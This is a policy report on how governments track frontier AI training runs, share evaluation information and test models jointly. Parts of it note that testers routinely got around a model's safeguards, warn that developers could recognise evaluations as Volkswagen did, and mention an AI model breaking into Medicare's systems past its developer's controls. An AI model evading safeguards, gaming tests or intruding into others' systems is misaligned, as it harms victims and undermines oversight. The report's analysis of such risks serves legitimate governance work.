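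These state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. All three laws also let developers meet at least the incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal standard, if the state recognises one.

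### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) reports that the science ministry treats systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP as "high-performance AI" with special safety duties. These developers must manage risks throughout the system's life and submit the results to the ministry, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The results cover safety work already done, and developers don't have to announce a training run before it begins.

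The size of a training run may not be enough on its own to trigger the Korean duty. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* explains that, under the draft, a system also had to meet criteria that the minister would set according to the state of the technology and the degree of risk. In September 2025, Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry believed no model in the world yet met the standard. By then the research group Epoch AI had estimated that the American company xAI had used several times 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3. The ministry may have had its other criteria in mind, but it also had no legal means of finding out the real figure, since no developer had to report one to it.

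Unlike TC260's voluntary guidance, China's mandatory filings don't depend on size. Under rules from 2022, a company whose algorithm could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of starting the service. The filing describes the service and the type of algorithm and includes a self-assessment. The 2023 measures on generative AI add a security assessment, and in practice the regulator registers a large model before the public can use it.

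The Chinese assessment covers training data in more detail than the American state laws do. Under a 2024 TC260 document, companies must check at least 4,000 samples of the data by hand, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Regulators therefore learn a good deal about a model's training data, mainly because they want to control its output. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, and officials must keep business secrets confidential. However, the 2023 measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory could complete the country's largest training run and file nothing under these measures as long as it kept the model to itself.

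### The federal rule that never took effect

The United States once required advance reports from developers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies developing such a model, or planning to, had to report their current and planned training, how they protected the training process and the finished model from theft, and the results of safety tests. The White House said in January 2024 that the government had begun to use these powers.

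Biden's order also required anyone who acquired a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total capacity. A cluster running at that speed could complete 10^26 operations in less than 12 days. With these reports, officials could have noticed a developer that had the hardware for a large run but had reported none.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed making these reports routine. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau if it had carried out a run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. The bureau would then send questions about training, security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect at most about 15 companies. A company that planned in September 2026 to start such a run on 1 February 2027 would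 have had to notify the bureau by 15 October, about three and a half months before training began.

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the department never issued a final rule. The revocation ended plans for a full reporting cycle, in which the government would have learned of a developer's plans, asked about them and then received regular updates. None of the state laws has replaced that cycle.

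Later federal policy has concentrated on models near release. A June 2026 order told agencies to design a voluntary framework by 1 August (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*). Under it, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they planned to release it to other trusted partners. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The final text rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the framework to build on the US institute's existing voluntary agreements to test models before release. Officials may learn a great deal about a model this way, including things the EU never sees, but only if the developer agrees and once there is a model to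 test.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit noted that it is not legally enforceable. None of these steps requires a company to notify the government when it starts a run. An external auditor might well see training records, but under the Accord, as in Illinois, the auditor would have that information and a public authority would not.

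### Two runs, seven authorities

These rules apply very differently to the two example runs from the first section, of 3.6 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a large American company has already registered in New York and Illinois. It starts a run on 1 February 2027 on the cluster of 20,000 A100 chips described earlier, and plans to sell the model in the United States, the EU and South Korea.

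| Authority | The run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | The run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | An estimate of the computation, within two weeks of the developer knowing it will pass 10^25; a Model Report around release, if the developer signed the code | The same |
| California | Nothing | A summary of any internal-use risk assessment, usually each quarter; a public report at release |
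| New York | Nothing | As in California; the company's registration does not mention the run |
| Illinois | Nothing | Similar reports; the framework and audit only from 2028 |
| South Korea | Nothing under the high-performance rules | Results of safety measures, if the system meets the ministry's criteria |
| US federal government | Whatever the company volunteers | The same |
| China | Nothing, unless the company offers the model to the public there | The same |

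At the chips' full rated speed, the smaller run would end around 8 April and the larger one around 10 September. Both would pass 10^25 operations on about 19 February. A developer that planned properly would notify the Commission before training began, and one that failed to foresee passing 10^25 would still have to do so by about 5 March, before either run ended.

The larger run would pass 10^26 operations in early August, but no American authority would receive a notice then. If employees started using the model in September and the company assessed the risks, New York's summary for the third quarter would be due by 30 October, about seven weeks after training ended. The public would have to wait until the model's release for a transparency report. If the company never released the model, no such report would follow in any of the three states, and the quarterly summary might be the only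 official record of the run.

The American states would receive no report of the smaller run, although the Commission would presume that the model poses a systemic risk. This gap comes only from the tenfold difference between the thresholds, so legislators could easily close it by aligning them. Moving American reports to the start of training would require new duties as well as a new threshold.

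### Is computation a good trigger?

California's legislature seems to have valued the main advantage of measuring computation, which is that developers can calculate it in advance. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A measure of capability does badly on the first criterion because nobody can test a model before it exists. The number of users is also known too late. Developers can know early how much they will spend on training, but that amount varies with chip prices and with whether a company rents or owns its computers.

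The total number of operations in a training run is becoming harder to count. In reinforcement learning, the model may learn from only some of its attempts at each task. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. If the model learns from one attempt in ten, each token it learns from takes about 10 × 2 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter, but a developer that counted only the learning would report 6.

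This can decide whether a law applies. Suppose the smaller of the two models goes through such a stage after pre-training, and the learning alone takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A narrow count gives a total of 5.6 × 10^25. A full count gives:

3.6 × 10^25 + (26 ÷ 6) × 2 × 10^25 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

The first total is well below the American threshold and the second is above it. All three state laws include reinforcement learning in the total, but their definitions don't specify whether discarded attempts count, so two honest companies could report very different totals for the same work. Regulators could settle this with a page of guidance.

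Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. New York's original law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The amended definition has no such clause. It counts the work the developer puts into the new model and its predecessors, but doesn't mention a separate model that supplied the answers.

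Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it work longer on each question. None of the thresholds includes this inference-time computation, because it isn't training. A registered model could become much better at finding software flaws when its users pay for more computation, with no change in its training total.

Better algorithms have a slower but broader effect. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match the larger example model with less than 10^26 FLOP after about two months, and the smaller one with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 15 months. The estimate comes from data up to 2023 and may not fit today's methods. But even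 if progress were half as fast, a fixed threshold would soon miss models it was meant to catch.

A developer has probably already built a highly capable model using less computation than either the EU or the American threshold. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3, and in January 2025 R1 performed about as well as a leading OpenAI model on several tests of mathematics and programming.

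These weaknesses matter less if a threshold is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler intend. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to notify the regulator and perhaps argue with it, which is a small burden compared with a training run of that size. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, and a filter is acceptable only if the law provides another way to reach such a model.

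In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial means of capturing the most advanced models, and the Commission can change the figure itself through a delegated act. In the three American states, a model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer is not a frontier model, however capable it is, and California's annual recommendations take effect only if legislators act on them. The argument that a threshold is only a first filter therefore works much better for the European rule than for the American ones. A state that wanted the same protection could keep its threshold for early notice and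 add a power to cover smaller models based on test results.

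## Which information about a model or training run can governments share with each other?

Governments can tell each other, at little risk, who is running a training run, roughly how large it is and when it should end. They have strong reasons never to share a model's weights (its parameters). Test results, test methods and details of safeguards are harder to decide on, because facts that help a government prepare for a dangerous model could also help someone misuse it.

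Political support for sharing grew in late 2026. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), issued on 9 November, participants agreed that better transparency and incident reporting were urgent and promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models. President Macron said everyone had committed to better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI poses real risks to collective security*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that "non-sensitive" evaluation results would go into a public directory, but reports no timetable or penalties in the French presidency's communiqué. The directory's contents would depend heavily on which results count as sensitive.

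### What each fact is good for

Some facts about a model are useful to a foreign government and nearly harmless if they leak. Others are the reverse.

| Information | What a foreign government could do with it | What a leak could give away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's identity | Contact the right company after an incident | Little, unless the project is secret |
| Training compute | Compare the run with its own legal threshold | How much a company is betting on its next model |
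| Dates | Prepare defences before release | Release plans, which interest competitors and investors |
| Location | Check the report against power use or satellite images | A target for spies or saboteurs |
| Architecture (the model's internal design) | Help its testers explain odd behaviour | Improvements that save a competitor computation |
| Training data | Look for hazardous material or its citizens' personal data | Personal data, costly datasets, evidence for copyright claims |
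| Evaluation methods | Repeat the test on other models | Ways to draw dangerous abilities out of a model |
| Evaluation results | Warn hospitals or banks about a particular threat | Which models are worth stealing, and for what |
| Safeguards | Judge whether the model's refusals will hold | Ways around them |
| Security measures | Judge how likely theft is | Weak points for a thief |
| Access to the model | Run its own tests | The model's abilities, and answers for training a copy |
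| Weights | Test anything without the developer's help | The whole model, permanently |

Officials also have to consider what a reader could work out by combining two facts. The rule of thumb for training computation works in reverse, so anyone who knows a run's size and the number of active parameters can estimate the amount of training data. For the larger example model from the first section:

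tokens ≈ FLOP ÷ (6 × parameters) = (1.2 × 10^26) ÷ (6 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^13

A developer that wants to keep secret that it trained on 20 trillion tokens would therefore want the authority to share only a range for the computation. If the entry gave 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a reader who knew the number of parameters could only tell that the developer used between about 17 trillion and 170 trillion tokens. If the entry left out the computation but described the hardware and gave exact dates, a reader could still multiply 20,000 A100 chips by 32 weeks at full speed and get the same 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

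Foreign ministries have little use for information about a model's architecture and training data, but testers need it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. The drawing is less impressive if the training data included many similar ones, as it may have. Similarly, a government can't tell whether a model passed a biology test by reasoning or by recall without some knowledge of the data.

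Limited access can also disclose more than the developer intends. Testers need fewer repetitions to get a reliable score if they can see the probability that a model gives each possible next token. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that testers can also use those probabilities to work out one of the model's internal dimensions, and suggest that a contract between the developer and the tester could deal with this risk.

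### Thurnherr's proposal

In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), Lara Thurnherr of King's College London gives a detailed proposal for how the British and American institutes should decide what to tell the rest of the Network. Both countries host frontier AI companies, so their institutes had more direct access to information than most members.

She thinks both institutes would gain from sharing. If institutes agreed on tests, companies would face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest standards. Openness would also build trust for closer cooperation later, and small institutes would repeat less of each other's work. But companies that cooperate voluntarily may stop if an institute passes on their secrets, and every additional recipient might leak them. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient independently has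 a 2% chance of leaking a document in a year. The chance of a leak is then 2% with one recipient and about 17% (1 − 0.98^9) with the nine other members of the Network.

Thurnherr would ask whether a piece of information includes sensitive proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are clearly no, the institute should share the information by default. If either is clearly yes, the institute should not give it to the Network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Otherwise, the institute should decide case by case, according to its country's priorities.

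Under this test, the institutes would by default share lessons about running an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, and testing software such as Inspect, which the British institute developed. Thurnherr also includes definitions of an AI incident, because an international reporting system would need agreement on how much damage makes an event an incident and what it means for an AI system to cause one. She would let each country set its own risk thresholds, but thinks institutes can use evidence to agree on how likely a harmful event is.

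Her case-by-case group contains unfinished safety research, forecasts of risks and capabilities, detailed evaluation methods, and test results for models already in use. Sharing detailed methods would let more institutes test for dangerous abilities, but the methods include techniques for bringing those abilities out. A forecast that a model could help with an attack might give a criminal a reason to steal that model. Whether to share test results depends largely on how detailed they are, since a summary may satisfy other institutes without upsetting the developer.

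She would withhold test results for unreleased models, access to those models, and proprietary information such as weights, datasets and algorithmic secrets. Economic competitors or rival states could benefit from any of these. She would also withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, because a thief could use them to learn how to break in.

Thurnherr admits that her categories are broad and that results on some topics can be much more sensitive than results on others. She also warns that too much sharing could leave every institute using the same methods, with the same faults. Her paper does not classify the simplest contents of a register, such as the developer's name and the size and dates of a run. Judged by her two questions, the name would normally be safe to share. The exact size of an unfinished run is arguably proprietary, so governments would probably have to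 decide case by case whether to share it.

She treated the British and American institutes as equally well placed, which no longer holds. In autumn 2026 it emerged that the US government had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it approved them, a policy it reversed in October, as NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports. Britain's access now seems to depend more on case-by-case American approval.

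Thurnherr expected institutes to depend less on companies' goodwill if they gained powers to compel disclosure. That has happened only in part. The EU can demand documents, and President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). But the British institute still gets early access to models through voluntary agreements, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes, so it has reason to guard what companies tell it.

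After the events of 2026, governments should also distinguish break-ins at AI companies from break-ins by AI models. Her reason for secrecy is strongest when someone breaks into an AI company, because the details expose the company's weak points. When a model breaks into someone else's system, as at Medicare, the victim needs to know which system the model entered, when, and what it took. A government can share that without explaining how the model got past its developer's controls.

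### Canada's openness by default

The Canadian AI Safety Institute prefers to share information by default and justify each exception. It wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of Canada's industry department (ISED). AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) presented it in July alongside the Network's first best-practice document.

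The Canadian guidance asks evaluators to disclose at least the purpose of a test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits of the result and any conflict of interest. The limits matter when one government acts on another's numbers. For example, if one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for a different choice of similar questions, is about 74% to 89% for the first model and 79% to 92% for the second. An official who saw only the scores might conclude that the second model is more dangerous.

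The institute would still withhold findings about jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its safeguards, and datasets with hazardous content, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and checked a dataset, and perhaps add invented examples. How much they disclose should depend on whether they are writing for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, or for the developer, who may need every detail to fix a flaw.

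The two proposals differ most on jailbreak methods. The Canadian institute names the Network's members among those who could receive them over a secure channel, while Thurnherr would decide case by case. This may be partly because Canada has fewer frontier developers to protect than the United States and would probably receive more such findings than it sent. The proposals also differ in purpose, since Thurnherr's helps an official decide whether to send a test result and the Canadian guidance helps decide what to put in it. The Canadian guidance is of little use for training runs because it covers tests of existing models.

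### Confidentiality law and export controls

An official may have no legal right to share some information, such as a company's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Unpublished architecture and training methods usually qualify, and plans for a future run may as well. In the United States, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secret without legal authority commits a crime.

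Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. *Recital 167* lists the protected interests, including trade secrets, national security and court proceedings. The Commission and member states may still exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, if they have an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article also doesn't affect the authorities' existing rights and duties to issue warnings, so the Commission should find it easier to send an incident alert than a company's Model Report. Most safety institutes aren't regulators, however, so a cautious lawyer might doubt that the rule on exchanges covers them.

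Ian Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* (2025) that Article 78 protects companies too well even inside the EU. He thinks a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence, while authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary". He would give companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the regulator would see the material in a secure setting. In support, he cites a 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit-scoring company could not decide for itself what to keep secret, though that case concerned data protection law. His criticism is also weaker for general-purpose models, since the Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request for documents.

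His distinction between publishing information and disclosing it in confidence is useful for sharing across borders. Disclosure to a foreign regulator with a legal duty of secrecy poses much less risk to a company than publication does, and an agreement between governments could create that duty. Developers could also consent to sharing in advance, perhaps through a notification form that asks which facts the authority may pass on and to which countries.

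Consent would not be enough where export controls apply. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, included "deemed exports", meaning access by foreign nationals inside the United States. Read literally, it would have required a licence for a British government tester working in Washington. According to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, and it extended to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers instead of trying to separate them by nationality.

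The order concerned access to the models and did not mention test results. But export controls can also cover technical information, so an American official would need legal advice before sending an ally a detailed account of how a controlled model works.

### Tests that both sides want to keep secret

Some tests lose their value when the developer learns the questions. If the questions enter a later model's training data, the model may memorize the answers, and its score no longer predicts how it would handle a new problem. Evaluators call this contamination. The Canadian institute recommends keeping part of every test set private and using it as a control. If a model scored 90% on the shared questions and 60% on equally difficult private ones, contamination would be a likely explanation. The institute thinks evaluators need to withhold a large share of the questions, because a developer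 can use published ones to generate thousands of similar questions for training.

This creates a problem for governments that want to test each other's models. The developer wants to protect its model from the tester, who wants to protect the test from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues call the task of satisfying both "mutual privacy", and they define a mutual privacy problem with sets. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the corresponding sets for what the evaluator wants to hide and what the owner needs. The problem arises when both pairs overlap:

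P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

In the first overlap, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the owner is reluctant to release. The second overlap is less obvious, because the owner has no direct need for the evaluator's questions. But the owner wants to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits, and the easiest way to check is to watch everything the evaluator does, which would reveal the questions.

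Evaluators usually send their questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could record them. Some developers offer not to keep customers' data, but evaluators may have no way to verify that they don't. Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software recognised emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and changed how the engine ran. An AI developer normally knows when a test is taking place, so it wouldn't need software to detect one.

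Bucknall and colleagues consider several solutions. One is a neutral intermediary that sees both the model and the test and gives each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. By 2025, researchers had designed such proofs for AI audits to protect the developer, but Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work that would let a developer prove it had not recorded an evaluator's questions.

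A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot read, might protect both sides. The model and the questions would go in separately, and only the score would come out. An early demonstration in 2024 did this for a simple benchmark, although the evaluator could still see the model's architecture.

If this worked for frontier models, Britain could test an American model without receiving the model or revealing the test questions. Until then, the most likely substitute is for the American institute to run the British test and return the score, which requires Britain to trust the institute. Keeping the developer uninformed can also make testing less effective. After an outside group tested one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach.

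### One record, three recipients

Suppose the US government holds a record of the larger example run, which lasts from February to September 2027, whichever office keeps the register, and has the legal right to share what it chooses. Suppose also that testers find the unreleased model solves 83 of 100 private tasks that involve finding software flaws. The United States might then send these versions to Britain, the whole Network and China.

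| Entry | United Kingdom | The whole Network | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name and a direct contact | Name | Name, with contact through the US government |
| Version | A code that identifies the tested model | The same code | The same code |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Dates | Start, end and planned release | Quarter in which training ends | Year in which training ends |
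| Location | Region and operator | Country | Country |
| Architecture and data | A short summary for testers | What the developer has published | What the developer has published |
| Evaluation method | Full method and some of the questions | How testers built the test, with invented examples | The name of a test both governments already use |
| Result | 83%, the range of 74% to 89%, and the kinds of flaw found | The score and range, after release | Whether the model passed an agreed level |
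| Safeguards | Known weaknesses, over a secure line | A general description | A general description |
| Security | Summary of an independent audit | Confirmation that an audit took place | Nothing |
| Access | Supervised tests before release | Ordinary access after release | Nothing beyond public access |
| Weights | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

Britain's version includes some information that Thurnherr would keep from the Network but might share with a trusted ally. The Network has to wait for the score because otherwise nine foreign governments would know what an American company was about to release. Recipients learn nothing about the model's design from the version code, which Bucknall and colleagues suggest could be an arbitrary label. If the developer used the same code at release, recipients could tell whether the public model was the one testers had examined.

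China's version contains little information, and at present the entry for the result would be empty because the two governments have not agreed on a test or level. Chinese officials would learn that a named American company had trained a very large model, but they would have no evidence of what the model could do or that the information was true. They could still use it as a basis for questions, and the United States would risk little by sending it.

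Governments may need to treat a discovery made during testing differently from the record itself. Suppose the model found an unknown flaw in software that hospitals in Britain and China both use. Anyone who received the details early, including an ally, could use them in an attack, but keeping the flaw secret would leave patients in both countries at risk. It would be sensible to tell the software's maker first, then warn every country with affected hospitals once a repair is ready.

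## What have agreements between allied governments produced?

Allied governments have agreed on a shared vocabulary and on tables that match one voluntary framework to another. The United States and the United Kingdom have gone further by testing unreleased models together. These tests are the most valuable result, because both governments learned about a model's dangerous abilities before the public could use it. Joint testing is also the easiest form of cooperation to lose. In September 2026 it emerged that the US government had asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers, and the agreement between the two countries gave Britain no way to object.

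### A transatlantic dictionary without "risk"

The EU and the United States set up their Trade and Technology Council in 2021 to coordinate policy. Its AI plan, the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022), created expert groups on terminology, on standards and tools, and on monitoring risks. The two sides planned to build a public collection of metrics, a tracker of existing and new risks, and tests that both could use. But the EU was negotiating a binding law and the United States was drafting voluntary guidance, so neither wanted the Council to limit its choices. A summary of the Council's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that both would keep "full autonomy" and that the Council would not produce standards.

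The clearest result is a list of terms, the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, first published in May 2023 with 65 entries. For most terms, experts compared a European and an American definition, then chose one or combined them. For "safety", the European side proposed a definition about accidents in machine learning, and the American side proposed one from an international technical specification. The experts chose the American proposal, under which a system should not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment".

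They also agreed to define model training as the process of establishing or improving a model's parameters with training data. A register of training runs could start from that definition, since it covers later fine-tuning as well as the main run. The definition doesn't settle whether two stages of training count as one run or two.

The experts left another 41 terms pending because lawmakers or agencies on one side were still defining them. These included "risk", "harm", "incident", "misuse" and "developer". Two governments would need most of these words to write an agreement to warn each other about serious incidents.

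The Council updated the list at a meeting in Leuven, Belgium, in April 2024, according to Nextgov's *US, EU update shared AI taxonomy, unveil new research alliance* (2024). The second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* adds 13 terms and amends 24. "Training data" and "deep fake" moved from the pending list to the agreed one, but the contents page still has no entry for "risk", "harm" or "incident". The experts removed public comments about pending terms before their review. They also took the absence of comments on 24 of the original terms as evidence of an emerging consensus, but this evidence seems weak because they had received only 34 contributions.

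More time might not have solved the problem. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) objects that EU product safety law already defines "safety" and "risk", and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret those definitions. Officials in a bilateral council can't change them. The two sides also mean different things by "risk". In American guidance it covers benefits as well as harms, as NIST (2025) notes, while the EU's AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore write a sound risk assessment under the American framework that doesn't answer the question a European regulator would ask.

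Leuven was the Council's last ministerial meeting before President Trump returned to office. In 16 months, the experts had produced definitions useful to engineers and people who draft standards, but they had hardly begun to define the terms officials would need to exchange warnings.

### Matching frameworks line by line

Crosswalks, which match the contents of one framework to another, require less agreement than a shared dictionary because each side keeps its own wording. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) matched NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations, to AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI systems. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), describes this as the first such exercise that either government had completed with another. According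 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework*, the crosswalk is meant to show users how adopting one framework can help them meet the criteria of the other.

One of the shorter matches in the table from NIST (2023) concerns suppliers:

| NIST framework | Matching items in AI Verify |
|---|---|
| MANAGE 3: the organisation manages the risks and benefits that outside suppliers bring | Transparency 1.1; Reproducibility 3.13; Data governance 8.1 to 8.3; Accountability 9.5 |

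Suppose a company in Singapore buys training data from a supplier and keeps records on it for AI Verify. If an American customer asks how the company meets MANAGE 3, the company can use its records under those items instead of starting again. The customer still has to read them, because the table doesn't show whether the Singaporean items cover everything NIST intends MANAGE 3 to cover. IMDA (2023) announced that the two frameworks "are aligned", which is somewhat more than a list of related items can prove.

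The 2025 crosswalk extends the exercise to generative AI and is more detailed because it matches individual actions. One action in NIST's guidance, GV-1.3-003, addresses concerns similar to those behind a register. Under it, developers of highly capable models should plan, before development, how they will regularly test whether the models could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. The crosswalk matches this action to a single Singaporean item, Safety 4.4.1. But the same item also matches seven other American actions, including two from the framework's section on monitoring after deployment. So a company could truthfully report that it satisfies Safety 4.4.1 without having made any plan before training began.

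In 2024, Japan and the United States compared first the terms and then the content of NIST's framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* also lists comparisons with two ISO/IEC standards and a South Korean guidebook. Other organisations can submit these comparisons, called crosswalks, and NIST staff check them before posting, so not all of them come from negotiations between governments. The crosswalks probably save companies some duplicated paperwork. They help regulators less, because the national frameworks are voluntary and the crosswalks match topics without comparing test scores or risk thresholds.

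### The memorandum of April 2024

On 1 April 2024 the US and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their AI safety institutes. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a common approach to testing, do research together, consider exchanging staff and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

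They also intended to share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The mention of contracts mattered because the institutes depended on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models. If a developer had given one institute a model on condition that nobody else saw it, the memorandum would not have entitled the other institute to see it.

The institutes did more than they had promised. They worked with Singapore to test a publicly available model, Llama 3.1 405B, in October and November 2024, according to NIST. They had also begun testing models not yet released to the public.

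### Two models, tested twice

US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then known, published their first joint results on 19 November, less than eight months after the memorandum. Each institute ran its own tests on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they worked together on methods and on interpreting the results.

| Area | American institute | British institute |
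|---|---|---|
| Biology | Five question sets from a public benchmark on practical research | Tests with unpublished results |
| Cyber | 40 public hacking challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in improving machine-learning models | Private tasks in software engineering and general reasoning |
| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks | Public and private jailbreaks |

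Using both private and public tasks made up for the weakness of each. Private tasks are less open to contamination, but outsiders can repeat only the public ones.

The clearest finding was that both institutes could routinely get around the model's safeguards, which agreed with earlier research on other models. In biology, the American institute gave the model software tools for some of the questions. With these tools, it did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but still did much worse than them on laboratory protocols and on planning how to clone DNA. The British institute kept its biology results private without giving a reason. They were probably too sensitive to publish, and if so, the results that outsiders can't judge may be the most important part of the cooperation.

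The cyber results were less clear. The institutes counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. The new Sonnet solved 32.5% of the American challenges, and the best of the other models solved 35%. With 40 challenges, that is a difference of one. On the 14 British tasks at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the new model solved 36% and the best comparison model 29%, which is again a difference of one task. The institutes expressed this uncertainty as a standard error, a measure of how far a score would typically move with a different sample of tasks. For the American score it is roughly:

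√(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.07

That is about 7 percentage points in either direction, so neither result shows which model was the better hacker.

In December the institutes published a similar report on o1, an early OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested it in biology, cyber and software development, but did not test its safeguards. This time the two institutes' cyber tests ranked the model differently. It solved 45% of the American challenges, ahead of the best comparison model at 35%. On the easiest British tasks it solved 79%, behind another model's 90%, and at apprentice level it tied for first place at 46%. An official who saw only the American results might have thought o1 was the most capable model yet at hacking, although the British results showed no advance. Some of the difference may be due to chance or to the choice of tasks.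 The early version of o1 also had trouble using software tools, and the institutes had to adapt their own programs to help it.

A foreign partner can also bring in expertise that an institute lacks. When o1 was tested, specialists from the US National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency read records of the model's attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were. A British institute working alone would have struggled to arrange this review.

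However, the tests had no agreed consequences. Both reports include a warning that the results don't indicate whether a model is safe or appropriate to release. Anthropic and OpenAI received the findings before release and could decide for themselves how to respond. The public did not see the Sonnet findings until four weeks after the model came out. The institutes also had no common definition of a harmful request, since NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* notes that ideas of acceptable use differ between the two countries.

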